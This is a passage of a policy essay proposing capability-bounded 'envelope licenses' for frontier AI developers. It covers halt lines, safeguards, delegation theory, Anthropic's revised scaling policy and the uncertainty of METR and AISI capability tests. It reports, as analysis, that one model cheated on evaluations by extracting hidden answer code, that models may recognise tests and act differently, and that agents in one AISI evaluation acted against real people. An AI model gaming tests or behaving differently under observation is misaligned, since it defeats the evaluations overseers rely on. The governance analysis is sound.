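The EU's voluntary code already uses several of these ideas. It gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. A developer that signs must define "risk tiers" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

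The European Commission's text also requires a safety margin when the developer judges whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for improvements after the test, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. In an envelope license, the tier above the model would be a bound, and the margin would separate the halt line from the danger line. But under the code, the developer sets both the tier and the margin and decides whether it may continue.

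For models not yet on the market, the code relies mainly on the developer's own checks. The developer may proceed with development only if it finds the risks acceptable. Throughout development, it must run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen in advance, which could be dates, amounts of compute, stages of training or access to new tools. It must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and by then it must normally also give a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

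After release, the developer has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, and also after material changes. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. So the regulator could wait months for a report on a model the company already used internally. The report does have to cover how the company has used the model to develop other models, and the techniques it plans to use over the next six months.

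It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, and Pistillo gives arguments on both sides. The Act covers companies that put AI systems into service, and it covers systems whose output is used in the EU, which could include internal use. But it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public.

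### Internal use

A license could also limit how a company uses its models. It could restrict the tools and networks they can reach, the number of copies that run at once, and the decisions they can make without human approval. The EU code lists tool access, the ability to run many copies in parallel, and the level of human oversight as possible sources of risk.

The developer sets these conditions itself, so it knows them in advance and can reverse them quickly, for example by cutting a network connection. Inspectors can check them against its logs. Limits on use also cover growth that a test of one model would not detect. If a company goes from 100 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to 10,000, they may do far more work even though the underlying model is the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are any less dangerous than one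 large model just because each took less compute to train.

Such limits are hard to write precisely. An agent may start other agents to help it, and a model without internet access may pass a request to one that has it. A license could avoid counting agents by limiting the number of chips the company uses to run them. Limits on use do not protect against a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere. They can also slow research. If staff had to ask the regulator before giving a model any new tool, the delays of case-by-case review would return.

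### Safeguards

A bound on safeguards is a minimum the developer must maintain. The license could require the developer to protect its models from theft, record what its agents do and keep the ability to shut them down. Inspectors can check many of these measures before training begins. The research organization RAND defines five levels of security for AI companies. A company at level three could probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders, but no company had reached that level as of September 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

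The EU code similarly describes the attackers a developer should be able to resist. These attackers include an outside group comparable to about ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. The code also lets developers phase in security as their models become more capable.

A license could allow a developer with stronger safeguards to develop more capable models before it had to stop. But inspectors can more easily confirm that a monitoring system exists than show that it would catch a model trying to evade it. A regulator that relied on safeguards alone might discover a weakness in them only when a much more capable model exposed it, so the license would still need a limit on capability.

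### Regulating the company

Most of the bounds above assume that a regulator can tell one model from another, which Kwon and Casper's work on internal systems shows is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose regulating the company as a whole. Their sample rules would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI companies to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight.

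A company covered by such a law might have to report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in any of its models. It might also have to report major decisions in between, whether it calls the result a new model or a change to an old one, so the law would not need to define a "new" model. The law could also cover dangers that limits on models would not address, such as the theft of an important algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or a company quietly abolishing an internal check on its own decisions.

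Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if regulation begins only when a company finds a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. A spending threshold avoids this problem because the duty to test applies whatever the tests find. An envelope license can impose the same duty from the start, but the company would still have a reason to avoid a high result, because one would halt its work.

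One objection to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They answer that other areas of law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. They admit that they have no very good solution to the problem that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers. An envelope license that applied only to the largest developers would not cover those smaller developers either.

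They leave open how strict the duties on companies should be, mentioning options from disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. An envelope license could fall within this range. The regulator would approve the company's procedures for testing, securing and supervising its models, and the company could continue development as long as it followed them. Inspectors could check those procedures at any time, without waiting for a new model. But the procedures alone would not limit capability, since a company could follow all of them and still build a model beyond the danger line. The license would also need a halt line that applied to the highest result from any model or combination of models in the company.

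The regulator then has to decide how specific each clause should be. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulation of frontier AI start mostly with broad principles and close oversight, and become more specific as knowledge improves. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and can encourage companies to treat safety as box-ticking. In an envelope license, a broad principle could work for safeguards, because developers may find better methods than the regulator had in mind. The halt line has to be a precise rule, because the developer must know exactly when to stop.

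### A specimen license

The license below is made up, including its conditions. It continues the example of a developer whose best model has a time horizon of two hours, well below that of the best models of 2026. A real license would also need legal definitions and penalties.

1. Starting model. This license covers the developer, all companies under common control with it, and every model they train, store or use. The starting model is Model A, which has a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate.
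2. Bounds. No model or combination of models may exceed a time horizon of 16 hours (the danger line) or reach the levels listed in this license for cyberattacks and biological weapons. No training run may use more than ten times Model A's training compute, including post-training and the generation of training data. The developer may run up to 1,000 agents at once. No agent may access the open internet or start a training run unless a named employee approves it.
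3. Safeguards. The developer must protect its models to the security standard named in this license, record all agent activity, and be able to shut down every agent within one hour. If a safeguard fails, the developer must stop using the affected models until it has fixed the problem.
4. Test schedule. Every four weeks, evaluators approved by the regulator test the developer's strongest models and combinations of models with the best available tools. They repeat the tests before any model gains a new type of tool and when a training run reaches half its compute limit.
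5. Halt line. If a test shows a time horizon of 12 hours or more, or evaluators cannot rule out that a model has reached a listed level, the developer must stop training and using the models involved within 24 hours. It may continue only with safety tests that the regulator approves.
6. Reporting. The developer sends the regulator all test results within five working days and reports any halt or failed safeguard within 24 hours. Every three months, it also forecasts when its models will reach the halt line.
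7. Restart. After a halt, the developer may resume work only with the regulator's written approval. The regulator must decide within 60 days and may set new bounds or require stronger safeguards. The halt stays in force until it decides.
8. Expiry. This license expires after 12 months, even if a halt has interrupted the work. To continue, the developer must apply for a new license with a new starting model.

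## How wide the bounds should be and why they tend to be loose

The specimen license allows three doublings of growth before the danger line and gives the regulator 60 days for a restart review. An envelope license still requires review, but at the bound, where the developer must stop and wait. The width of the license determines how often that happens.

Suppose a license is W doublings wide, capability doubles every T months, and a restart review takes R months. The developer works for W × T months before it reaches the bound. If it applies for a new bound E months ahead, the first E months of the review run alongside its work, and it waits only for the remaining R − E months. If E is at least as long as R, it doesn't wait at all. The share of time it spends halted is:

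max(0, R − E) / (W × T + max(0, R − E))

If the doubling time is four months, a review takes three months and the developer does not apply early, a license one doubling wide allows four months of work before each review, so the developer is halted 43% of the time. A license three doublings wide allows a year of work before each review, which reduces the share to 20%. The table also shows the effect of applying two months early, and how many versions the developer builds between reviews if it produces one every three weeks.

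| Width | Growth between reviews | Versions between reviews | Time halted, no early application | Time halted, applying two months early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling | 2 times | 6 | 43% | 20% |
| 2 doublings | 4 times | 12 | 27% | 11% |
| 3 doublings | 8 times | 17 | 20% | 8% |
| 6 doublings | 64 times | 35 | 11% | 4% |

Bounds wide enough to avoid much of the delay of case-by-case review also authorize models that no regulator has examined. If developers did not apply early, a regulator that wanted them halted for no more than 10% of the time would have to grant almost seven doublings of capability at once. Capability could then grow more than a hundredfold before anyone had to approve it.

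Applying early is a better way to reduce waiting than widening the license. A developer is halted 20% of the time under a license three doublings wide, and also under a license one doubling wide if it applies two months early. Under the wide license, models can become eight times as capable as the last one the regulator reviewed. Under the narrow license, the regulator reviews a model at about 71% of the current bound, and the next bound is only 2.8 times that model's capability.

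But the developer has to predict when it will reach the bound. If it expects to get there in four months and plans to apply after two, and the doubling time then falls to two months, it reaches the bound on the day it applies and spends 60% of its time halted instead of 20%. Pressure to widen the license would therefore be greatest when capability was growing fastest.

The three-month review is an assumption, and real reviews could be much shorter or longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework, gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report. At that speed, a developer with a license one doubling wide would be halted about 20% of the time, even if it didn't apply early for the next license. But Anthropic (2026) reported that its studies of biological risk, including an extensive laboratory trial, take so long that more powerful models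 are available by the time they finish. If a regulator needed evidence of that kind and it took six months to gather, the developer would be halted 60% of the time with a license one doubling wide and 33% of the time with one three doublings wide.

### Delegation up to a cap

Economists have studied a similar problem, called delegation, since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. A principal, such as a regulator, leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal can't pay the agent according to the result, so its only tool is to limit the agent's choices. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that if the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, the best policy is to let the agent choose freely within an interval. An envelope license sets such an interval, with the bound at the top.

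For example, suppose the highest safe level of capability is somewhere between zero and ten doublings above today's models. The developer knows the level but always wants to go one doubling beyond it. The regulator considers every value in the range equally likely, and its loss grows with the square of the distance from the highest safe level. The regulator's best cap is then nine doublings. If the developer wanted to go three doublings too far, the best cap would be seven. If the developer wanted to go five or more too far, the regulator should ignore the developer's knowledge and fix the level at five. In each case, the best cap equals the average highest safe level across the situations where the cap constrains the developer.

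A developer with a stronger interest in pressing ahead should get a narrower license, but a regulator may not know how strong that interest is. The regulator could offer companies a choice between licenses to find out. However, Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that a single cap for everyone is better if the principal (here, the regulator) is sufficiently averse to bad outcomes. In *Relational Delegation* (2004), Alonso and Matouschek studied a principal who faces the problem repeatedly, and found that a threshold works well when the agent's bias (here, the developer's interest in pressing ahead) is small. Their principal meets a new agent each time, whereas an AI regulator would deal with the same few companies for years, and those companies could plan around its next decision.

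The developer also has to spend money to find out what its models can do. In *Benefiting from bias*, Ball and Gao (2024) studied an agent who must pay to learn. The best set of choices to allow the agent still has a cap, but it also excludes options around the one the agent would have picked without learning anything. Similarly, a license could forbid a developer to continue on its usual schedule unless it has run the required tests.

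How well these results carry over to frontier AI depends on whether their assumptions hold there. A developer knows more than a regulator about its own models, but it may not know at what capability level the danger begins. The example above also treats stopping one doubling too early as just as bad as going one doubling too far, but if going too far could cause a catastrophe, the cap should be lower. The most doubtful assumption is that the developer's interests are aligned with the regulator's, since a company gets the revenue from a stronger model but bears only part of the harm. The theory also assumes that the regulator sticks to the cap it announced, which may be hard under pressure.

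### Hard quotas and speed limits

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator who knows even less. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer privately learns more about which it is as development proceeds. The regulator learns nothing and doesn't know what the developer might discover or how soon. Koh and Sanguanmoo looked for the policy that gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns.

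That policy charges a fixed fee at the start and nothing more for development up to a hard quota, beyond which development is prohibitively expensive. Below the quota, the developer can respond freely to what it finds. Because the developer is keener on development than the regulator, any finding bad enough to make it stop would make the regulator want to stop too. The quota covers what the paper calls "weak optimism", where the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator would not be, even with the same evidence.

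Weak optimism is most dangerous when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. As long as no disaster happens, the developer becomes more confident and continues, even if the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that without a quota, the regulator's worst-case losses can be unlimited. A tax that rises in proportion to development can fail in the same way, although one that rises steeply enough gives some protection.

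The quota is the level that maximizes the combined expected benefit to the developer and the regulator, given what both believed at the outset. The developer's gains count because the regulator collects them through the fee. When the regulator can also learn, it should raise or lower the quota, but only as its own beliefs change. Under an envelope license, test results that the regulator had checked could therefore justify a higher bound, but a company's assurance that it has become more confident would not.

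*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds the possibility that some side effects become visible only with time, however much a company develops in the meantime. The best policy is then a cap for each date, which the regulator updates as it learns. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. Waiting is also useful if safety research can reduce the danger in the meantime.

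An ordinary envelope license limits how far capability can grow but not how fast. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the developer in the specimen license could go from two hours to 16 hours in six months instead of a year. A speed limit of one doubling every four months would prevent that, and it would constrain the developer only if progress were faster than expected.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also asked whether a regulator would still want to enforce its policy when the time came. The regulator may lose its reason to enforce a limit once the technology has advanced, and a company that expects it to give way may change its behavior to influence the next rule. If the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy, among those with the same worst-case guarantee, that the regulator never has reason to abandon, because each cap is already its best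 choice given what it knows on that date.

Several assumptions in both models fit frontier AI only partly. Development is irreversible in that people can't unlearn how to build a model, but a company can stop using one, and a halt depends on this being possible. The regulator also needs a reliable measure of how far development has gone, but training compute and test scores are both imperfect. If the regulator wanted more development than the company did, the company might stop too early for the regulator, and the argument for leaving it free below the quota would no longer hold.

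The most important difference is that each model has a single developer. A quota on one company may allow another to overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, so their support for speed limits as a method doesn't mean they want tight limits now.

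### General and specific permits

Administrative lawyers frame the same choice as one between specific and general permits. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) distinguishes specific permits, for which an agency gathers extensive facts about one applicant's plans before deciding, from general permits. General permits require very little information from applicants and involve little or no public participation (Legal Planet, *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, 2014). The US Army Corps of Engineers uses both kinds for dredging and filling waters under the Clean Water Act.

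In their original 2014 article, Biber and Ruhl conclude that general permits can effectively address many complex problems if certain conditions hold. Permits have uses beyond approving or refusing an activity. Jotwell's review of the article lists six benefits, including revealing information, helping with enforcement and limiting officials' discretion. A regulator that chooses a general permit to save effort may lose some of the information a specific permit would have produced.

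The first grant and the restart review of an envelope license resemble specific permits, and the period in between resembles a general permit. A general permit is easiest to justify when each new activity is much like the last, because an agency can then judge the whole class in advance. But the last model developed under an envelope license could be eight times as capable as the first, so the license would need much more testing and reporting than a typical general permit.

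In *General Permits*, Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016) accept Biber and Ruhl's argument in theory but contend that agencies such as the Army Corps often abuse general permits in practice. Two of the three are environmental lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy organization. They object to how officials use general permits, which the economic models leave out.

### Why bounds drift upward

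A regulator could choose a sensible width at the start and still end up with loose bounds, because bounds that are too tight get more attention than bounds that are too loose. If a bound is too tight, everyone can see that the company's staff and chips are idle and its customers are waiting. If it is too loose, nothing may go wrong for years. Suppose half of a regulator's bounds are one doubling too tight and half are one doubling too loose. If companies get all the tight ones corrected on appeal and nobody challenges the loose ones, the bounds end up half a doubling too loose on average, even though the regulator had no bias.

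The developer also has an advantage in any argument over a bound, because it knows its models better, has run more tests, and can choose which results to emphasize. The forecasts that the specimen license requires could reduce this advantage if the regulator published them and later scored their accuracy. If a company forecast that it would take a year to reach a bound but reached it in six months, the regulator would have a concrete reason to set narrower bounds for it next time. The scoring must penalize errors in both directions, because otherwise a company could avoid penalties by always predicting very fast growth. Forecasts would also be less useful after a sudden change in training methods, when past accuracy is a poor guide to future accuracy.

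Each uneventful extension also becomes an argument for the next one. The strength of that argument depends on how likely a harmful model would have been to reveal itself. Suppose the regulator starts out 90% confident that further development is safe and wants to be 99% confident. If each doubling had a 50% chance of exposing any danger, four uneventful doublings would raise its confidence to 99.3%. If the chance was only 10%, four would raise it to 93%, and it would take 23 to pass 99%. A year without incidents is weak evidence of safety if nobody has tried to misuse a dangerous ability, or if the model behaves well only under current conditions.

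An expiry date forces the regulator to review the license even if no test has reached the halt line. This helps most when capability grows slowly on the chosen measure but risk has increased in other ways, for example because the developer has given its models more access. It does little when capability grows fast, because the developer reaches the bound before the license expires. Renewal can also become routine, and it gives the developer a regular opportunity to ask for wider bounds.

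If bounds tightened by default, the developer would have to justify keeping them wide. A first license might allow three doublings, the second two, and the third one, unless the regulator found good evidence for not tightening. If each review took three months and the developer did not apply early, the share of time that development was halted would rise from 20% to 27% and then 43%, which would give the developer a strong reason to produce that evidence. The rule should reduce the room for further growth without lowering the bound below the level already reached. Otherwise, a renewal could make the company's existing models illegal, and few regulators would go through with that. Even this milder rule might not survive if officials considered the automatic halts pointless.

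Competition also pushes toward loose bounds. A company that has to stop falls behind rivals that continue, and it can argue that stopping does the public no good if a less careful company builds the same model. This argument has already changed the industry's best-known voluntary bounds.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say that the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next capability level in place before its models reached that level. The policy's changelog lists several changes even before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

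| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A full assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements instead of three | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones |
| October 2024 | No fixed sixfold safety buffer in testing | The science was too immature to set a precise buffer |
| October 2024 | A threshold for autonomous replication now triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards | The abilities, at the level first considered, didn't require stronger safeguards |
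| May 2025 | Its current security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | The main threats at that level didn't depend on employees stealing a model |
| February 2026 | No general pledge to pause | One company's pause could leave less careful rivals in the lead |

Anthropic tightened its policy in some ways, adding a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and another for weapons development in March 2025. But the version that took effect on February 24, 2026, weakened the policy's central promise by committing Anthropic to delay development only in certain situations. One is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Another is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, which it would then have to match. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years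 of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

The same revision removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research, which covered automating an entry-level researcher's work. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had promised to explain in detail, once that threshold was reached, how it had reduced the risk.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that overall risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused and others didn't, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says that thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Federal action on safety had been slow, which left little hope that governments would impose the same limits on everyone. Some of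 the safeguards for higher levels may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that company leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers that quickly without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting deployment so heavily that the effect would be similar. In the formula above, R would then include the time needed to build the safeguards as well as review them. If R were two years, a developer with a license three doublings wide would spend 67% of its time halted.

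Karnofsky also argues that a stricter commitment is not always safer. A company can bind itself to measures that later prove unhelpful, and its staff may meet the letter of the rules without reducing risk. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. The rewritten policy took effect on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff, but he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the model probably didn't prompt it.

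In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund, who were also critical at first, worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will weaken their own policies. They also think a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and that a report calling the risk too high while justifying a release would not have the same effect.

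Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading, partly because the old pledge was weaker than it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They point out that Anthropic didn't lower its existing safeguards. The company revised the policy four more times between April 2 and July 8, 2026.

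This history supports the idea that bounds drift upward, but the reasons for each change matter. A regulator should raise a bound when the ability beyond it proves less dangerous than expected, as Anthropic did in 2024 for autonomous replication. The 2026 change rested mainly on competition and the burden of compliance, neither of which made the models safer. Anthropic did follow its policy when compliance was manageable. In May 2025, when it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping people make weapons was low, it activated stronger safeguards even though the evidence was unclear. But it gave up the pause pledge when keeping it might have meant stopping for years.

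### Separating the bound from the license

Anthropic's experience is an imperfect guide to a legal license, because the company set its own bounds and bore the cost of every halt. A public regulator doesn't lose revenue when a developer stops, but the officials who grant licenses would hear the developer's complaints and might take the blame for the delay. They would also learn, as Anthropic did, that it can be unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, and that declaring it crossed is the more burdensome choice. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to make that declaration.

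Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by having one agency decide how much capability is acceptable with a given level of safeguards, and another issue licenses and conduct restart reviews within those bounds. The licensing agency then couldn't settle a dispute with a company by raising the bound. It would have to ask the other agency, which could demand evidence about the danger and disregard the cost of the halt to one firm. Anthropic itself now says third parties should probably decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is good enough.

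Separating the body that sets the bounds from the licensing agency also has drawbacks. The body would be further from the tests and might rely on the agency for its information. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result, under which a quota should change only when the regulator's own beliefs change, suggests that the body needs its own evaluators. An extra decision also takes time. If it added a month to a three-month restart review, a developer whose bounds were one doubling wide and who did not apply early would be halted 50% of the time instead of 43%. A government that wanted faster development could still appoint people who agreed with it to both bodies.

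Public scoring is easier to introduce, and Anthropic already does some of it. Its new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals that the company doesn't treat as binding but promises to grade publicly. Williams and Freund value the roadmap but object that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Under a license, the regulator could grade the company's progress instead.

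None of these measures addresses the argument about rivals. A regulator can do that only by applying comparable bounds to every developer near the frontier. A national license could bind companies within its jurisdiction but not developers abroad, so a halted company could still point to foreign rivals when it asked for a higher bound.

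## Where to set the halt line when tests are infrequent and inexact

The margin between the halt line and the danger line has to cover both how much a model's capability may grow before work stops and how much a test may understate that capability.

### The halt-line formula

Suppose a model scores just below the halt line, so work continues. The next test comes d days later, and work takes another L days to stop. If capability doubles every T days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>(d+L)/T</sup> in the meantime. The first score may also have been too low. If the model's true capability could be up to e times its score, the regulator can keep it from passing a danger line D only by setting the halt line no higher than:

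D / (e × 2<sup>(d+L)/T</sup>)

If the danger line is 32 hours on METR's 50% time horizon, and the time horizon doubles every 89 days, then testing every 14 days with a 7-day delay lets capability grow by a factor of about 1.2 before work stops. This lowers the halt line to 27 hours. Test error lowers it much further. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 3.4 times the estimate, and allowing for an error of that size lowers the halt line to about 8 hours, a quarter of the danger line.

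| Change to the example | Halt line |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.0 hours |
| Tests every day | 8.8 hours |
| Tests every three months | 4.4 hours |
| Doubling time of 45 days | 6.8 hours |
| Error factor of 1.7 | 16 hours |

Testing every day instead of every two weeks would raise the halt line by less than an hour, while halving the error factor would double the line. Growth between tests would use up as much of the margin as test error does only if tests were about five months apart.

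Daily tests may not be possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that one evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. These could in theory finish in a day, but setup, restarts and human review of suspicious runs typically extend the process to at least one to two weeks. By then the developer may have a newer version, so the delay in the formula has to include the time the evaluation takes. If the evaluation took two weeks and stopping work took another seven days, the halt line would be 7.2 hours.

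Testing can also be interrupted. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents in one of them acted against real people. AISI reported the incident in August and could resume most evaluations around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a license had relied on those evaluations, the gap between tests would have grown to a month or more. With a 60-day gap, the halt line in the example would be 5.6 hours, and a developer whose model had scored seven hours at the last test should already have stopped. A license therefore needs a rule for missed tests, such as a halt line that falls with each week of delay.

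By this formula, the specimen license leaves far too little room for error. Its danger line is 16 hours and its halt line is 12, with tests every four weeks and one day to stop. At a four-month doubling time, capability could grow by a factor of 1.2 between a test and the next halt, so the model could cross the danger line if the test understated it by more than a factor of 1.13. To allow for an error factor of 3.4, the halt line would have to be four hours, one doubling above the starting model. If each restart review took three months and the developer didn't apply early, it would then spend 43% of its time halted, compared with 22% under the 12-hour line.

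### Why time horizons are so uncertain

METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

To find that point, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's estimate for it was 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". A few months earlier, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a much narrower interval of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

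The table applies the halt-line formula to four of METR's estimates, keeping the 32-hour danger line and the same test schedule.

| Model | Estimate | Interval | Error factor | Halt line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours | 2.2 | 12.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 3.4 | 8 hours |
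| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 | 7.7 hours |

The developer of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have continued, while the developers of the other three would have had to stop. Since the error factor varies by model, a license could replace the fixed halt line with a requirement to halt when the upper end of the interval, multiplied by expected growth, reaches the danger line.

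In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours from its task suite were unreliable. Evaluators using that suite could not have said with any confidence whether a model had passed a 32-hour danger line, but they could have checked an 8-hour halt line.

The intervals also leave out some sources of error. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. A shift as large as GPT-5's would move a model from six hours on the old suite to more than nine on the new one, past the 8-hour line. A license would have to specify the test version and how to convert scores when the test changes.

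Human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to account for this. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Such a shift would do little harm if the regulator had set the danger line using the same tasks, because the line and the scores would move together. It would matter more if the regulator had chosen 32 hours based on what a skilled person can do in that time.

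Models can also cheat on tests. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's usual method counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because this removed the only data for several long tasks.

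METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. Under a license, this would be weak evidence, because the test is partly meant to discover whether a model has broken from the trend, and the trend itself can't show that.

A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. This could distort a score even if the developer did not deliberately run a weak test.

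Tests can also overstate capability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures greatly overstate how long a task AI can complete in real research, which is messier than a self-contained test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports him. It estimates that from March to October 2026, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A 50% time horizon on those tasks would therefore be only a few hours.

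*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, and the new results are much higher. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That would put them beyond the example's 32-hour danger line. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, which would leave the example's halt line almost unchanged, at 8.2 hours.

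The update also included tasks that depend on judgment, where models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. A regulator worried about AI systems taking over AI research might set a separate halt line for judgment tasks, because a single time horizon could trigger a halt due to strong coding skills while research judgment was still poor.

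### Tests that models outgrow

A test can measure progress only while models pass some of it and fail the rest, and that period can be short. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set in September 2026, according to QbitAI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% at the release in March 2026 and a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup that September.

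Neither test measures a dangerous ability directly, but AISI's cyber tests have followed a similar course. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of tasks in which models find and exploit security flaws. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that the limit understates the models' abilities, but without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

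AISI built harder tests in response. One is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the network took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. At an 89-day doubling time, capability grows about 3.2 times in five months. The designers of a halt-line test would therefore have to design it for models much more capable than those that exist when they begin.

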